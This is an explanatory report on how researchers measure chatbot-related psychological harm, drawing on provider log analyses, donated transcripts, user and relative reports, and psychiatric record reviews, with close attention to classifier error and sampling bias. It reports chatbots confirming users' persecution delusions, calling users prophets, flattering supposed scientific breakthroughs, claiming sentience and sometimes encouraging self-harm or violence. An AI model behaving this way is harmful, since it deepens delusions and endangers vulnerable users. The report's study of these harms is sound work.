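| 5,000 | 4,997 to 5,003 | 4,970 to 5,030 |
| 700 | 697 to 703 | 670 to 730 |
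| 7 | 4 to 10 | −23 to 37 |

A provider that found 700 affected users among a million could therefore publish the total under differential privacy with little loss of accuracy. Describing what those 700 people had in common is much harder. When Liu and colleagues tightened the privacy settings in a test on public chat data, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics still covered fell from 72% to 8%. Even the first small step, which removed only 11% of the clusters, cut topic coverage by 36%. The researchers suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which. Rare topics are the obvious candidates. The strictest setting was still fairly loose, since its three ε values add up to 4 and e⁴ is about 55.

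Urania also protects single conversations rather than people. Hiding all 60 of Person B's conversations in a count of conversations would require 60 times as much noise. A count of users avoids this, because each person can change it by only one. Google has since applied Urania to real image requests in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), but that study describes how people use the product and does not measure harm.

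### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

A provider can avoid losing rare cases by classifying every conversation first and then clustering only the relevant ones. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* with 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", which they define as a person having inaccurate beliefs, or making value judgements or taking actions that do not reflect the person's own values.

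The analysis had four stages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, three for the potential for disempowerment and four for "amplifying factors" that might make it more likely. Opus next summarised the relevant behaviour, and a Clio-style process clustered the summaries. The rates come from Opus's ratings, so minimum cluster sizes do not affect them.

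| Scale | What "severe" means | Severe | Conversations in the moderate and severe clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | 0.076% | 7,200 (0.48%) |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 7,883 (0.53%) |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 13,172 (0.88%) |
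| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis | about 0.3% | 31,222 (2.1%) |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | over 0.01% | 4,150 (0.28%) |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the AI | over 0.01% | 3,850 (0.26%) |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or deity | over 0.01% | 539 (0.04%) |

The percentages in the last column are the cluster totals divided by the full sample. They could be slightly low if the clustering dropped some small groups.

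In one severe cluster, Claude told users they were right that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it assured users that they were prophets or divine beings. But a conversation like Person B's might not count towards the 0.076%, because the cluster in which Claude congratulated users on supposed breakthroughs in physics and mathematics is rated only moderate.

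Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

### What the validation leaves open

The sample is so large that chance has little effect on the estimate. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. Classification errors are a much bigger concern.

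To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The second measure is lenient because it counts a moderate conversation rated severe as a success. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every label except the severe ones, so it would score 80% if a fifth of the labels were severe.

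Even if every rating is within one level of the truth, the count of severe conversations can be far off, as two hypothetical scenarios show. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion and about 6,060 as moderate. If it had rated 10% of the truly moderate conversations as severe and made no other errors, only about 470 would really be severe, or 0.03% of the sample. If its only error had instead been to rate 40% of the truly severe conversations as moderate, about 1,900 would really be severe, or 0.13%.

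Larger errors could matter even more, because so many of the screened conversations were mild or harmless. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of those as severe, those errors would account for about 1,030 of the 1,140 severe ratings. Fifty labels are far too few to rule out a 1% error rate, since even a perfect score on 50 conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The detailed accounts of persecution and prophecy in the clusters make it unlikely that so many of the severe ratings were wrong, though Sharma and colleagues warn that the cluster summaries did not always describe the conversations accurately.

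The labelled conversations also came from a different source, chats that users had submitted to Anthropic by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The researchers oversampled conversations that an early classifier had rated severe, and they report no results reweighted to match ordinary traffic. The labels therefore cannot provide the error rates needed for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Privacy partly explains the use of submitted chats, since the researchers looked at no user data without permission. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes classifiers for similar risks, recommends testing them on synthetic and public conversations to avoid routine reading of private ones, but cautions that their calibration may not carry over to live traffic.

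The screening step is less of a problem. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, Haiku kept about 88% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it also kept 88% of the severe reality distortion cases in ordinary traffic, correcting for the missed cases would raise the rate from 0.076% to 0.086%. But the test compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how many cases both would miss.

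### From potential to actual harm

"Potential" describes the conversation, not what happened to the person afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had become real, or "actualised". For example, they counted users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written for them.

The analysis found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270), and no actualised distortion of value judgements. In one cluster of about 50 conversations, users reported adopting conspiracy theories and then ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. Some reported losing money or getting into legal trouble. Nobody checked these reports or estimated how many of the outcomes would have occurred without Claude.

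Sharma and colleagues consider the two rates likely lower bounds, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the rates. The researchers adjusted these classifiers on only a handful of real examples, and argued that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched the feedback data. That check would reveal a very high false-alarm rate but could miss a moderate one. If Opus wrongly flagged signs of actual harm in 5% of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, those errors would account for about half of the 720.

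### What a single conversation cannot show

Because of privacy restrictions, the study analysed each conversation separately. Person B might start with ordinary questions about physics. In the second week Claude praises his ideas a little too warmly, and in the third he stops sleeping. A classifier could reasonably rate most of these conversations "none" or "mild", even though the change over three weeks is alarming.

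An analyst who sampled conversations at random would probably miss the change. If a provider sampled 1% of conversations and Person B had 60, there would be a 55% chance that the sample contained none of them, a 33% chance that it contained one, and a 12% chance that it contained two or more. Even if it contained two or more, nothing in the data would connect them to each other. The analyst would need to sample people instead and classify each person's whole history.

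Language models may also have trouble with signs that accumulate slowly within one conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) compared conversations in which users revealed details of their distress close together with conversations in which the details were spread out. Two Claude models met support workers' standards in 68% to 97% of conversations when the details were close together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out. The gap was larger for other models. The test measured the quality of replies, but a classifier built on a similar model could easily overlook the same clues.

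The order of events is also lost. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common among users who seemed vulnerable. Without earlier conversations, no one can tell whether these users became vulnerable before or after they began to rely on Claude.

### Scaling up to 76,000 conversations a day

To illustrate the scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of those would involve severe reality distortion potential. They call the assumed volume conservative, given the size of ChatGPT's user base.

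The arithmetic is right, but it applies a rate from Claude.ai to a hypothetical product with other users and perhaps other models. About 62% of the sampled conversations used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between providers. The mix of topics alone could change the result. If all the severe cases came from the 60% of conversations that were not about software, a chatbot with the same behaviour but 90% non-software conversations would produce 114,000 severe conversations a day.

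Uncertainty about the severe rating also makes this figure uncertain. Under the two scenarios above, with true rates of 0.03% and 0.13%, it would be about 31,000 and 127,000. The figure also counts conversations, not people harmed, and 76,000 conversations a day could come from 76,000 people having one each or 7,600 people having ten.

### A rising trend among people who give feedback

Sharma and colleagues also report that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This result comes from 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic keeps these for longer than ordinary conversations, which it deletes too soon to measure a change over that period.

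People who rate conversations are not typical users. Signs of actualised reality distortion reached about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, about 20 times the share in ordinary traffic that December. A constant difference would not bias the trend, but who gives feedback, and why, may have changed. As models improve, for instance, fewer programmers have a reason to complain about broken code. If coding fell from 60% to 30% of rated conversations, the share of everything else would rise from 40% to 70%, even if those other conversations had not changed.

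The researchers tested this explanation by looking within the six areas with the highest rates, including mental health and personal relationships, and found that rates had risen there too. A changing mix of topics therefore cannot explain the whole increase. But the people who give feedback could also have changed within each area. Thumbs-up rose from 76% to 84% of ratings over the year to October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential received thumbs-up more often than average. If satisfied users became more willing to click thumbs-up, the sample would contain more of these conversations.

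The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have been more sudden. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any one cause. A provider could avoid much of this ambiguity by running the same classifier on a random sample of conversations every week and storing only the totals.

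### Newer uses of the tool

Anthropic has since used the tool to measure political misuse. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and estimates that about 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. That is about five conversations, if the percentage refers to the whole sample. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005% because of chance alone, before allowing for classification errors. The estimate is good evidence that detected violations were rare, but finding ten cases in a later sample of the same size would not be good evidence that violations had doubled.

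Researchers outside the company have also begun to use the tool. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three groups designed their own studies, while Anthropic ran the data collection and gave them only aggregate results. Researchers at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, received results from a similar number of programming sessions. Anthropic reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found, 250,000 ordinary conversations would include about 190 with severe reality distortion potential. That is enough for a rough estimate of how common such conversations are, but much rarer harms would again fall below the minimum cluster size.

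## Donated transcripts and self-reported cases

Provider logs cover millions of people but seldom show what happened to them. Researchers who work with donated transcripts, or with written accounts by users and their relatives, usually know that something went badly wrong, and often what, but their data cover only a few people and they can't tell how many similar cases they are missing.

### How logs and accounts reach researchers

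Many of the cases that researchers have studied came through one support group, the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, helped found it after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital. He searched Reddit for similar stories and invited the people who posted them to fill in a form. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he messaged about 25 people in the first week and got around ten replies, six of which described a death or a hospital stay. That high rate applies only to people who had posted about a bad experience and then answered a stranger's message.

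The group now has around 200 members, and its moderators have put willing members in touch with researchers and journalists. News coverage in turn brings in new members. James, a man in New York State who was trying to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, joined after recognising his own story in an article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter whom the chatbot had persuaded that he was inventing a new kind of mathematics. People whose experiences are unlike those in the news are less likely to make that connection, so new cases may come to resemble published ones. In August 2025 Brisson was hearing of almost one new case a day, according to Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*, but that count depends on how many people have heard of the group.

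Some users give their transcripts directly to journalists. Micky Small, a writer, gave CBS News hundreds of pages of chat logs after ChatGPT told her that she had lived thousands of past lives. Other transcripts become public through lawsuits.

Users have a right to download their ChatGPT histories, and they can donate them to researchers whether or not they were harmed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected data from 300 people this way, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) paid crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories. But many people drop out or decline. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) completed the initial study and donated their histories. A follow-up with those 767 yielded 425 histories, or 15% of the original group.

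Donors also differ from people who decline. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and 237 of them shared their chats. People with lower well-being, long-standing users and those who confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users were less likely to. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman model, which estimates how the chance of donating depends on a person's characteristics and corrects the results for it. They could do this only because the 894 people who kept their chats private had also answered the survey. Studies that recruit through a support group have no such information about people who never came forward.

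Person B, who believed he had found a hidden law of nature, could have been missing from the data for several reasons. If he had died, his log would have reached researchers only if his sister had known about the chatbot, gained access to his account and agreed to share what she found. If he had deleted the conversations out of shame, his export would not contain them. If he still believed in his discovery, he would probably see no harm to report. Someone who talked to a chatbot about physics every night and came to no harm has no reason to contact a support group.

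### Publicly shared chats

Users can also publish a conversation by creating a link to it, and journalists and researchers have collected these chats in bulk. The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 shared ChatGPT transcripts in 2025. Its reporters reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and found dozens with delusional characteristics, according to Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*.

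Users had chosen which chats to share, so the collection was not the "random assortment" Landymore called it. The reporters then chose long chats to read. If "dozens" means 40, delusional chats made up about 40% of those the reporters read and 0.04% of the whole collection. The 40% is probably far too high for the collection, because delusions tend to develop in long conversations. The 0.04% is a minimum, because the reporters did not read the rest. Neither figure estimates how common delusional chats are among ChatGPT conversations in general.

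Shared conversations may underrepresent some harms and overrepresent others. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of shared conversations with five chatbots, warns that people probably share what they consider appropriate or valuable, which would exclude most suicidal conversations. But people who think they have discovered a law of nature may be especially eager to share their chats, so signs of grandiosity could be overrepresented.

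Margins of error do not account for differences between shared and unshared chats. The Washington Post studied 47,000 shared English-language chats, and its staff sorted a random sample of 500 by topic. Its method note, which the web page *chatgpt usage* reproduces, gives a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points. The standard formula gives exactly this figure for a random sample of 500 from 47,000, so the margin reflects only chance in drawing the sample. The difference between shared and unshared chats could be much larger.

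Comparing two collections does not solve the problem either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses ShareChat alongside WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded. It cautions that any contrast between the two mixes differences in collection method, geography and model version.

### The Stanford study of delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of donated transcripts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they sought volunteers for research on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm, and they obtained more logs through the Human Line Project. Their final dataset contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. They excluded logs that were not in English, files they could not easily process and logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Because of the last exclusion, the study cannot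 estimate what share of people who report harm from chatbots have had delusions.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, which they reduced to 28. Each code is a label for something a message may contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the cutoff was 9 for codes about self-harm and violence, and for a few others, to reduce false alarms.

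On average across participants, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or echoed the user's views. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative position in a conversation.

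To validate the codes, the researchers judged 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random, with three people rating each message. The model's agreement with the majority rating, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the human raters was similar, at 0.613 on a related measure.

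The model also tended to overcount, which these averages don't show. Among the 280 randomly chosen messages, the model found the code in question in 49 and the human majority in only 25. The model's flags were much more reliable for some codes than for others. The majority confirmed 13 of 14 flagged claims of sentience and 8 of 12 flagged cases of delusional thinking by users. It confirmed only 4 of 13 messages flagged as giving the user or the user's ideas grand significance, a category that reportedly made up 37.5% of chatbot messages. The error rates are also uncertain because there are so few labels. For example, 8 out of 12 is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 35% to 90%.

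Two researchers checked every user message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The count of 69 suicidal messages is more likely to be too low than too high, because the check removed false alarms but could not find messages the model had missed.

The results on how chatbots responded are weaker. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the suicidal messages, and violence after 33.3% of the violent ones. Both percentages could be much too high, because most human reviewers confirmed only three of the ten messages flagged for each of these two chatbot codes in the validation sample. The complete check covered only the users' messages.

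### How a few heavy users can dominate

One participant's log contains 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the two largest logs make up 48%. Five people donated a single conversation each, and together these account for less than 1% of the messages.

An analyst can pool all the messages or calculate a percentage for each person and average the results. Pooling gives the heaviest users the most influence, while averaging gives a log of 125 messages as much weight as one of 121,415. Moore and colleagues' headline percentages are averages. The pooled figures below combine their counts with the message totals in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same 19 users.

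| Feature | Share of pooled messages | Average of participants' shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| User expresses romantic interest | 13.6% | 5.8% |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 21.5% | 9.1% |

Pooling all messages instead of averaging each person's rate hardly changes the figures for delusional thinking, but it more than doubles those for romance. A gap like this appears when a few heavy users have very high rates. For example, if one of 19 people received 31% of all chatbot messages and half of those were romantic, while the rate for each of the other 18 was 5%, the pooled share would be 19% and the average 7%.

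Severe events are also concentrated among a few participants. Only three sent five or more messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and two sent five or more expressing violent thoughts. The percentages for how chatbots responded may therefore largely describe a few people's conversations.

Any conclusion about harmed users in general is based on a sample of 19 people, however many messages they wrote. For example, all 19 treated the chatbot as a person, but even if they had been a random sample of harmed users, the true share of harmed users who do so could be as low as 85%.

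### Features among harmed people and risk among users

It would be a serious mistake to read the 15.5% as a user's chance of becoming delusional. It is a share of messages, and the people who wrote them are in the study because their logs showed delusions. Even a feature that appears in almost every harmed person's log may reveal little about risk. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(harm | feature) = P(feature | harm) × P(harm) / P(feature)

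The left side is the chance that a user whose log contains the feature comes to harm. The Stanford study addresses only P(feature | harm), the share of harmed users whose logs contain the feature. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs, or about 95%. The other two parts are the share of all users who come to harm and the share of all users whose logs contain the feature.

Suppose that 100 in a million users are harmed, and that 95 of those 100 have seen their chatbot claim sentience. Whether users who see such claims are at higher risk depends on how often unharmed users see them too.

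| Unharmed users who see the claim | All users who see it | Chance of harm among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.94% |
| 10% | 100,085 | 0.095% |
| 50% | 500,045 | 0.019% |
| 95% | 950,000 | 0.01% |

All four rows are consistent with what Moore and colleagues found. In the last row, users who see the claim are no more likely to be harmed than anyone else. If harm were ten times rarer, the chance of harm would be about ten times lower in every row.

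### How the informant changes the result

Written reports cover more people than transcripts do, but they depend on who writes them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), based mainly at King's College London, analysed reports submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand reports and 90 second-hand ones, the latter mostly from relatives and partners.

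Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements. They coded delusions as present in 102 reports (55%). The first two raters agreed about delusions in 70.8% of cases, for a kappa of 0.52. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so these figures imply chance agreement of about 39%. Short accounts often omit how firmly someone held a belief, and another pair of raters could have reached a noticeably different total.

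The differences between the two kinds of report are often larger than any plausible coding error.

| Feature | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Suspected first episode of a mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
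| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |
| Death by suicide | not applicable | 4% |

Some of these gaps probably reflect what each informant can see. People who lose insight don't recognise that they are ill, so they are badly placed to report that loss. A sister may notice that her brother has stopped seeing his friends without having read the chat in which a bot encouraged him to hurt himself. Morrin and colleagues point out that relatives may also write mainly about the most severe or conspicuous cases. Both kinds of informant are likely to know about a hospital stay, and the two columns nearly agree on that item.

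The questions also affect the results. The form for relatives and friends has a direct question about whether the person became isolated, and it lists isolation again among the harms to tick. It has no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% includes only people whose informants happened to mention one, and the combined figure of 32% is almost certainly too low. Someone who read only the first-hand reports could conclude that most victims already had a psychiatric diagnosis, while someone who read only the second-hand reports could conclude that hardly any did.

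Combined figures also depend on the mix of first-hand and second-hand reports. Isolation appears in 57% of all 185 reports. With the rate in each group unchanged, the combined figure would have been about 36% if nine in ten reports had been first-hand, and about 79% if nine in ten had been second-hand.

All four suicides are known only from second-hand reports. Dividing four by all 185 reports would be misleading, because 95 were written by the people they describe, who could not have reported their own suicides. Dividing by the 90 second-hand reports gives 4.4%, which is the share of suicides among cases that someone else chose to report, not a user's risk of suicide. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection, meaning that they point to a possible harm without estimating how common it is or what caused it.

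The King's College London and Stanford studies both found that belief in AI consciousness was common. Both relied on the Human Line Project for cases and may include some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The group removed identifying details before sharing its material, which makes any overlap hard to check.

### What this material can establish

A single well-documented log is enough to prove that chatbots sometimes take part in severe delusional episodes, whatever the rate. One of the 19 Stanford participants believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated and corroborated the events described in some of the other logs.

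Logs also preserve the order of events. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict a user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate influence on the chatbot, but that influence lost half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but took nearly twice as long to fade. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had a half-life of about 2.5 turns, and on average this influence roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional.

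This suggests that a chatbot keeps a delusion going after endorsing it because it tends to remain consistent with what it has already written. Mehta and colleagues caution that prediction does not prove causation. A sleepless night or a change of subject could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and the model also treats the labels as error-free.

Researchers can test for such a mechanism in other models. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns transcripts from 18 donors into 677 conversation histories and examines how newer models continue them. Newer models need testing because 81% of the Stanford messages for which the model is known involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The test can show whether a newer model would still encourage a user like Person B, but not how many such users the model has.

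### What unharmed users would add

With histories from unharmed users, researchers could estimate the share of those users whose logs contain each feature, which is one of the quantities missing from Bayes' rule. They could then run what epidemiologists call a case-control study, which compares the odds of a feature among harmed and unharmed users. If 95% of harmed users and 50% of unharmed users had seen their chatbot claim sentience, the odds would be 19 to 1 and 1 to 1, giving an odds ratio of 19. If the harm is rare, users who had seen the claim would be about 19 times as likely to come to harm as those who had not. Researchers can calculate the odds ratio without knowing how many users come to harm.

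The comparison group would need to have used chatbots about as much as the harmed group. Suppose a chatbot claims sentience in one message in 1,000, regardless of the user. Someone who receives 100 messages has about a 10% chance of seeing the claim, while someone who receives 10,000 is almost certain to see it. If the harmed users had talked to the chatbot more, a larger share of them would have seen the claim, and the chatbot would wrongly appear to have behaved differently with them.

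The nearest thing to such a comparison is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 766 donors through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, without asking for people who had been harmed. On a standard questionnaire, 195 of them had at least moderate symptoms of depression. These donors sought support in 11.3% of the conversations examined, compared with 5.3% for the rest, but ChatGPT's average sycophancy scores were almost identical for the two groups, at 3.86 and 3.83. Uncritical agreement was somewhat more common in the group with more symptoms, but that difference was not robust to adjustment for conversation topic, model and other factors.

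The sycophancy in the Stanford logs may therefore not set harmed users apart. This evidence is indirect, because depression is not delusion, the two studies measured sycophancy differently, and Sehgal and colleagues did not validate their model-generated labels. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) offers another way to avoid selecting for harm. It surveyed people with recent suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other serious mental health problems who had used a chatbot for support, whether or not it had helped them.

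All these donor studies rely on convenience samples. No study yet seems to have recruited donors by probability sampling, in which every user has a known chance of selection. Such a study would find few cases on its own. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm in a year and 27% of people agreed to donate, 10,000 invitations would produce about 2,700 histories, about three of them from harmed users. The study would be far more useful for supplying unharmed users to compare with cases from clinics or support groups, but both groups would have to come from the same population. About 69% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed concerned people in North America, so a comparison group drawn from ChatGPT's users worldwide would differ from them in many ways other than harm, including language and access to health care.

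## Clinical record review

A psychiatric service writes notes on every patient it treats, so researchers who search those notes for harmed patients know how many patients the search covered. Case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient, and donated transcripts lack this denominator. However, many notes on harmed patients contain no mention of the chatbot.

Two groups published studies of this kind in 2026. One searched the records of a Danish region's psychiatric service and found signs of chatbot-related harm in 0.07% of patients. The other searched those of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, and found what it called "AI psychosis" in 0.013%. (The Danish figure equals OpenAI's estimate for weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania, but only by coincidence, since the two count different things over different periods.)

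### From notes to cases

Both groups followed the same basic procedure. They defined a population, such as everyone who had at least one contact with the service between two dates, and searched those patients' notes for keywords. Raters read the matching notes, decided whether chatbot use seemed to have done harm, and sorted the cases by type of harm or by the part the chatbot played. The researchers then divided the number of harmed patients by the number of patients seen to get the share harmed.

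A keyword search is a crude classifier that trades sensitivity against precision. Searching for "AI" would match a note about a patient who believes an AI is sending her messages, but it would also match notes where doctors use "AI" to mean aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. Searching for "ChatGPT" produces fewer irrelevant matches but misses patients who used another AI product. If Person B's psychiatrist wrote only that he "developed a theory of physics on his computer at night", a search for chatbots would miss him.

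Raters who read only the notes that match a keyword cannot find missed cases, and reading a random sample of the other notes would help little. The Danish service produced 10.7 million notes. If raters read 3,000 notes without a keyword and found no cases, there could still be up to about 10,700 missed notes by the rule of three. Reading the complete notes of some patients with new delusions would be more efficient, because missed cases are more likely among them.

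### The Danish study

The Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, appeared in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. It covers the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with the region's psychiatric services, and staff wrote 10,712,856 notes about them.

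The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each, generated with ChatGPT. The published list contains "ChatGBT" twice and lacks "ChatGTP", an easy typo to make. It also lacks "AI" and the name of any other chatbot. The researchers left out other chatbots' names because ChatGPT dominated the market and people often use its name for chatbots in general.

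The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers independently judged whether each note was compatible with harm, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They used broad criteria, counting chatbot use if it might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, for example by feeding a delusion or mania, being used for compulsive checking, or answering questions about suicide methods. The paper doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed before discussion.

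Thirty-eight patients met the criteria. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidality or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The other 16 fell into seven smaller categories, including mania, depression and compulsions, for which the researchers withheld exact counts to protect patients' identities. Each patient received one label, so someone with both delusions and suicidal thoughts would be counted under only one. About 61% of the 38 were male, compared with 48% of all patients, but a difference of that size could be due to chance in such a small group.

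The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their illness, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Psychiatrists have much more reason to write down that a chatbot confirmed a patient's delusion than that it helped with a job application, so these figures do not show that harm is about as common as benefit among psychiatric patients.

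### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt searched their hospital's records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Their study, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026, covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026.

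An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the selection. The researchers searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that were unrelated to AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. That left 73 patients, whom three raters divided into three groups.

- In 28 patients, chatbot use had made psychotic symptoms worse. The researchers call this group "AI psychosis", which is not an official diagnosis.
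- Another 17 had used chatbots neutrally, for instance to look up recipes.
- The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but no note documented that they had used a chatbot.

The first group makes up 0.013% of all patients, or about one in 7,700. For each of these 28 patients, the raters also chose one of four roles that the chatbot might have played. The definitions and counts below come from *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), an article on the Russian science news site N+1.

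| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplifier | It worsened existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 (64%) |
| Object | It became the focus of delusional beliefs | 6 (21%) |
| Catalyst | It set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 (11%) |
| Co-author | It developed a harmful story together with the patient | 1 (4%) |

No one has clinically validated this rating system, and the roles can be hard to distinguish from notes alone. To tell an amplifier from a co-author, a rater needs to know what the chatbot wrote. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that some patients disclose their chatbot use but not what they shared with the chatbot. A psychiatrist who knows only that B "talks to ChatGPT about physics" could not say whether the chatbot supplied the theory or merely praised it.

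Patients in their first psychotic episode made up 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%), compared with three of the 17 neutral users (18%) and eight of the 28 patients with delusions about AI (29%). Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

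That may be right, but a first episode does not mean that the chatbot started the illness. The raters judged it to be a catalyst in only three patients, so they gave it some other role in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes. Symptoms often begin well before anyone seeks treatment.

Age could also explain part of the difference. Лищук reports that the patients with AI psychosis were significantly younger than the others. Younger people are more likely to be having a first episode.

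Differences in note-taking are another possible explanation. When someone falls ill for the first time, doctors and relatives search for a reason and may ask about everything the person has been doing. They may ask less about the tenth relapse of a patient who has had schizophrenia for 20 years. Suppose clinicians recorded harmful chatbot use in half of first episodes and a fifth of later ones. The 17 and 11 recorded patients would then represent 34 and 55 actual patients, and the true share in a first episode would be 38%, not 61%. The two comparison groups reduce this problem, since their notes also had to mention AI, but they don't remove it if doctors are more willing to blame a chatbot for a new illness than for an old one.

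### Why the two shares differ

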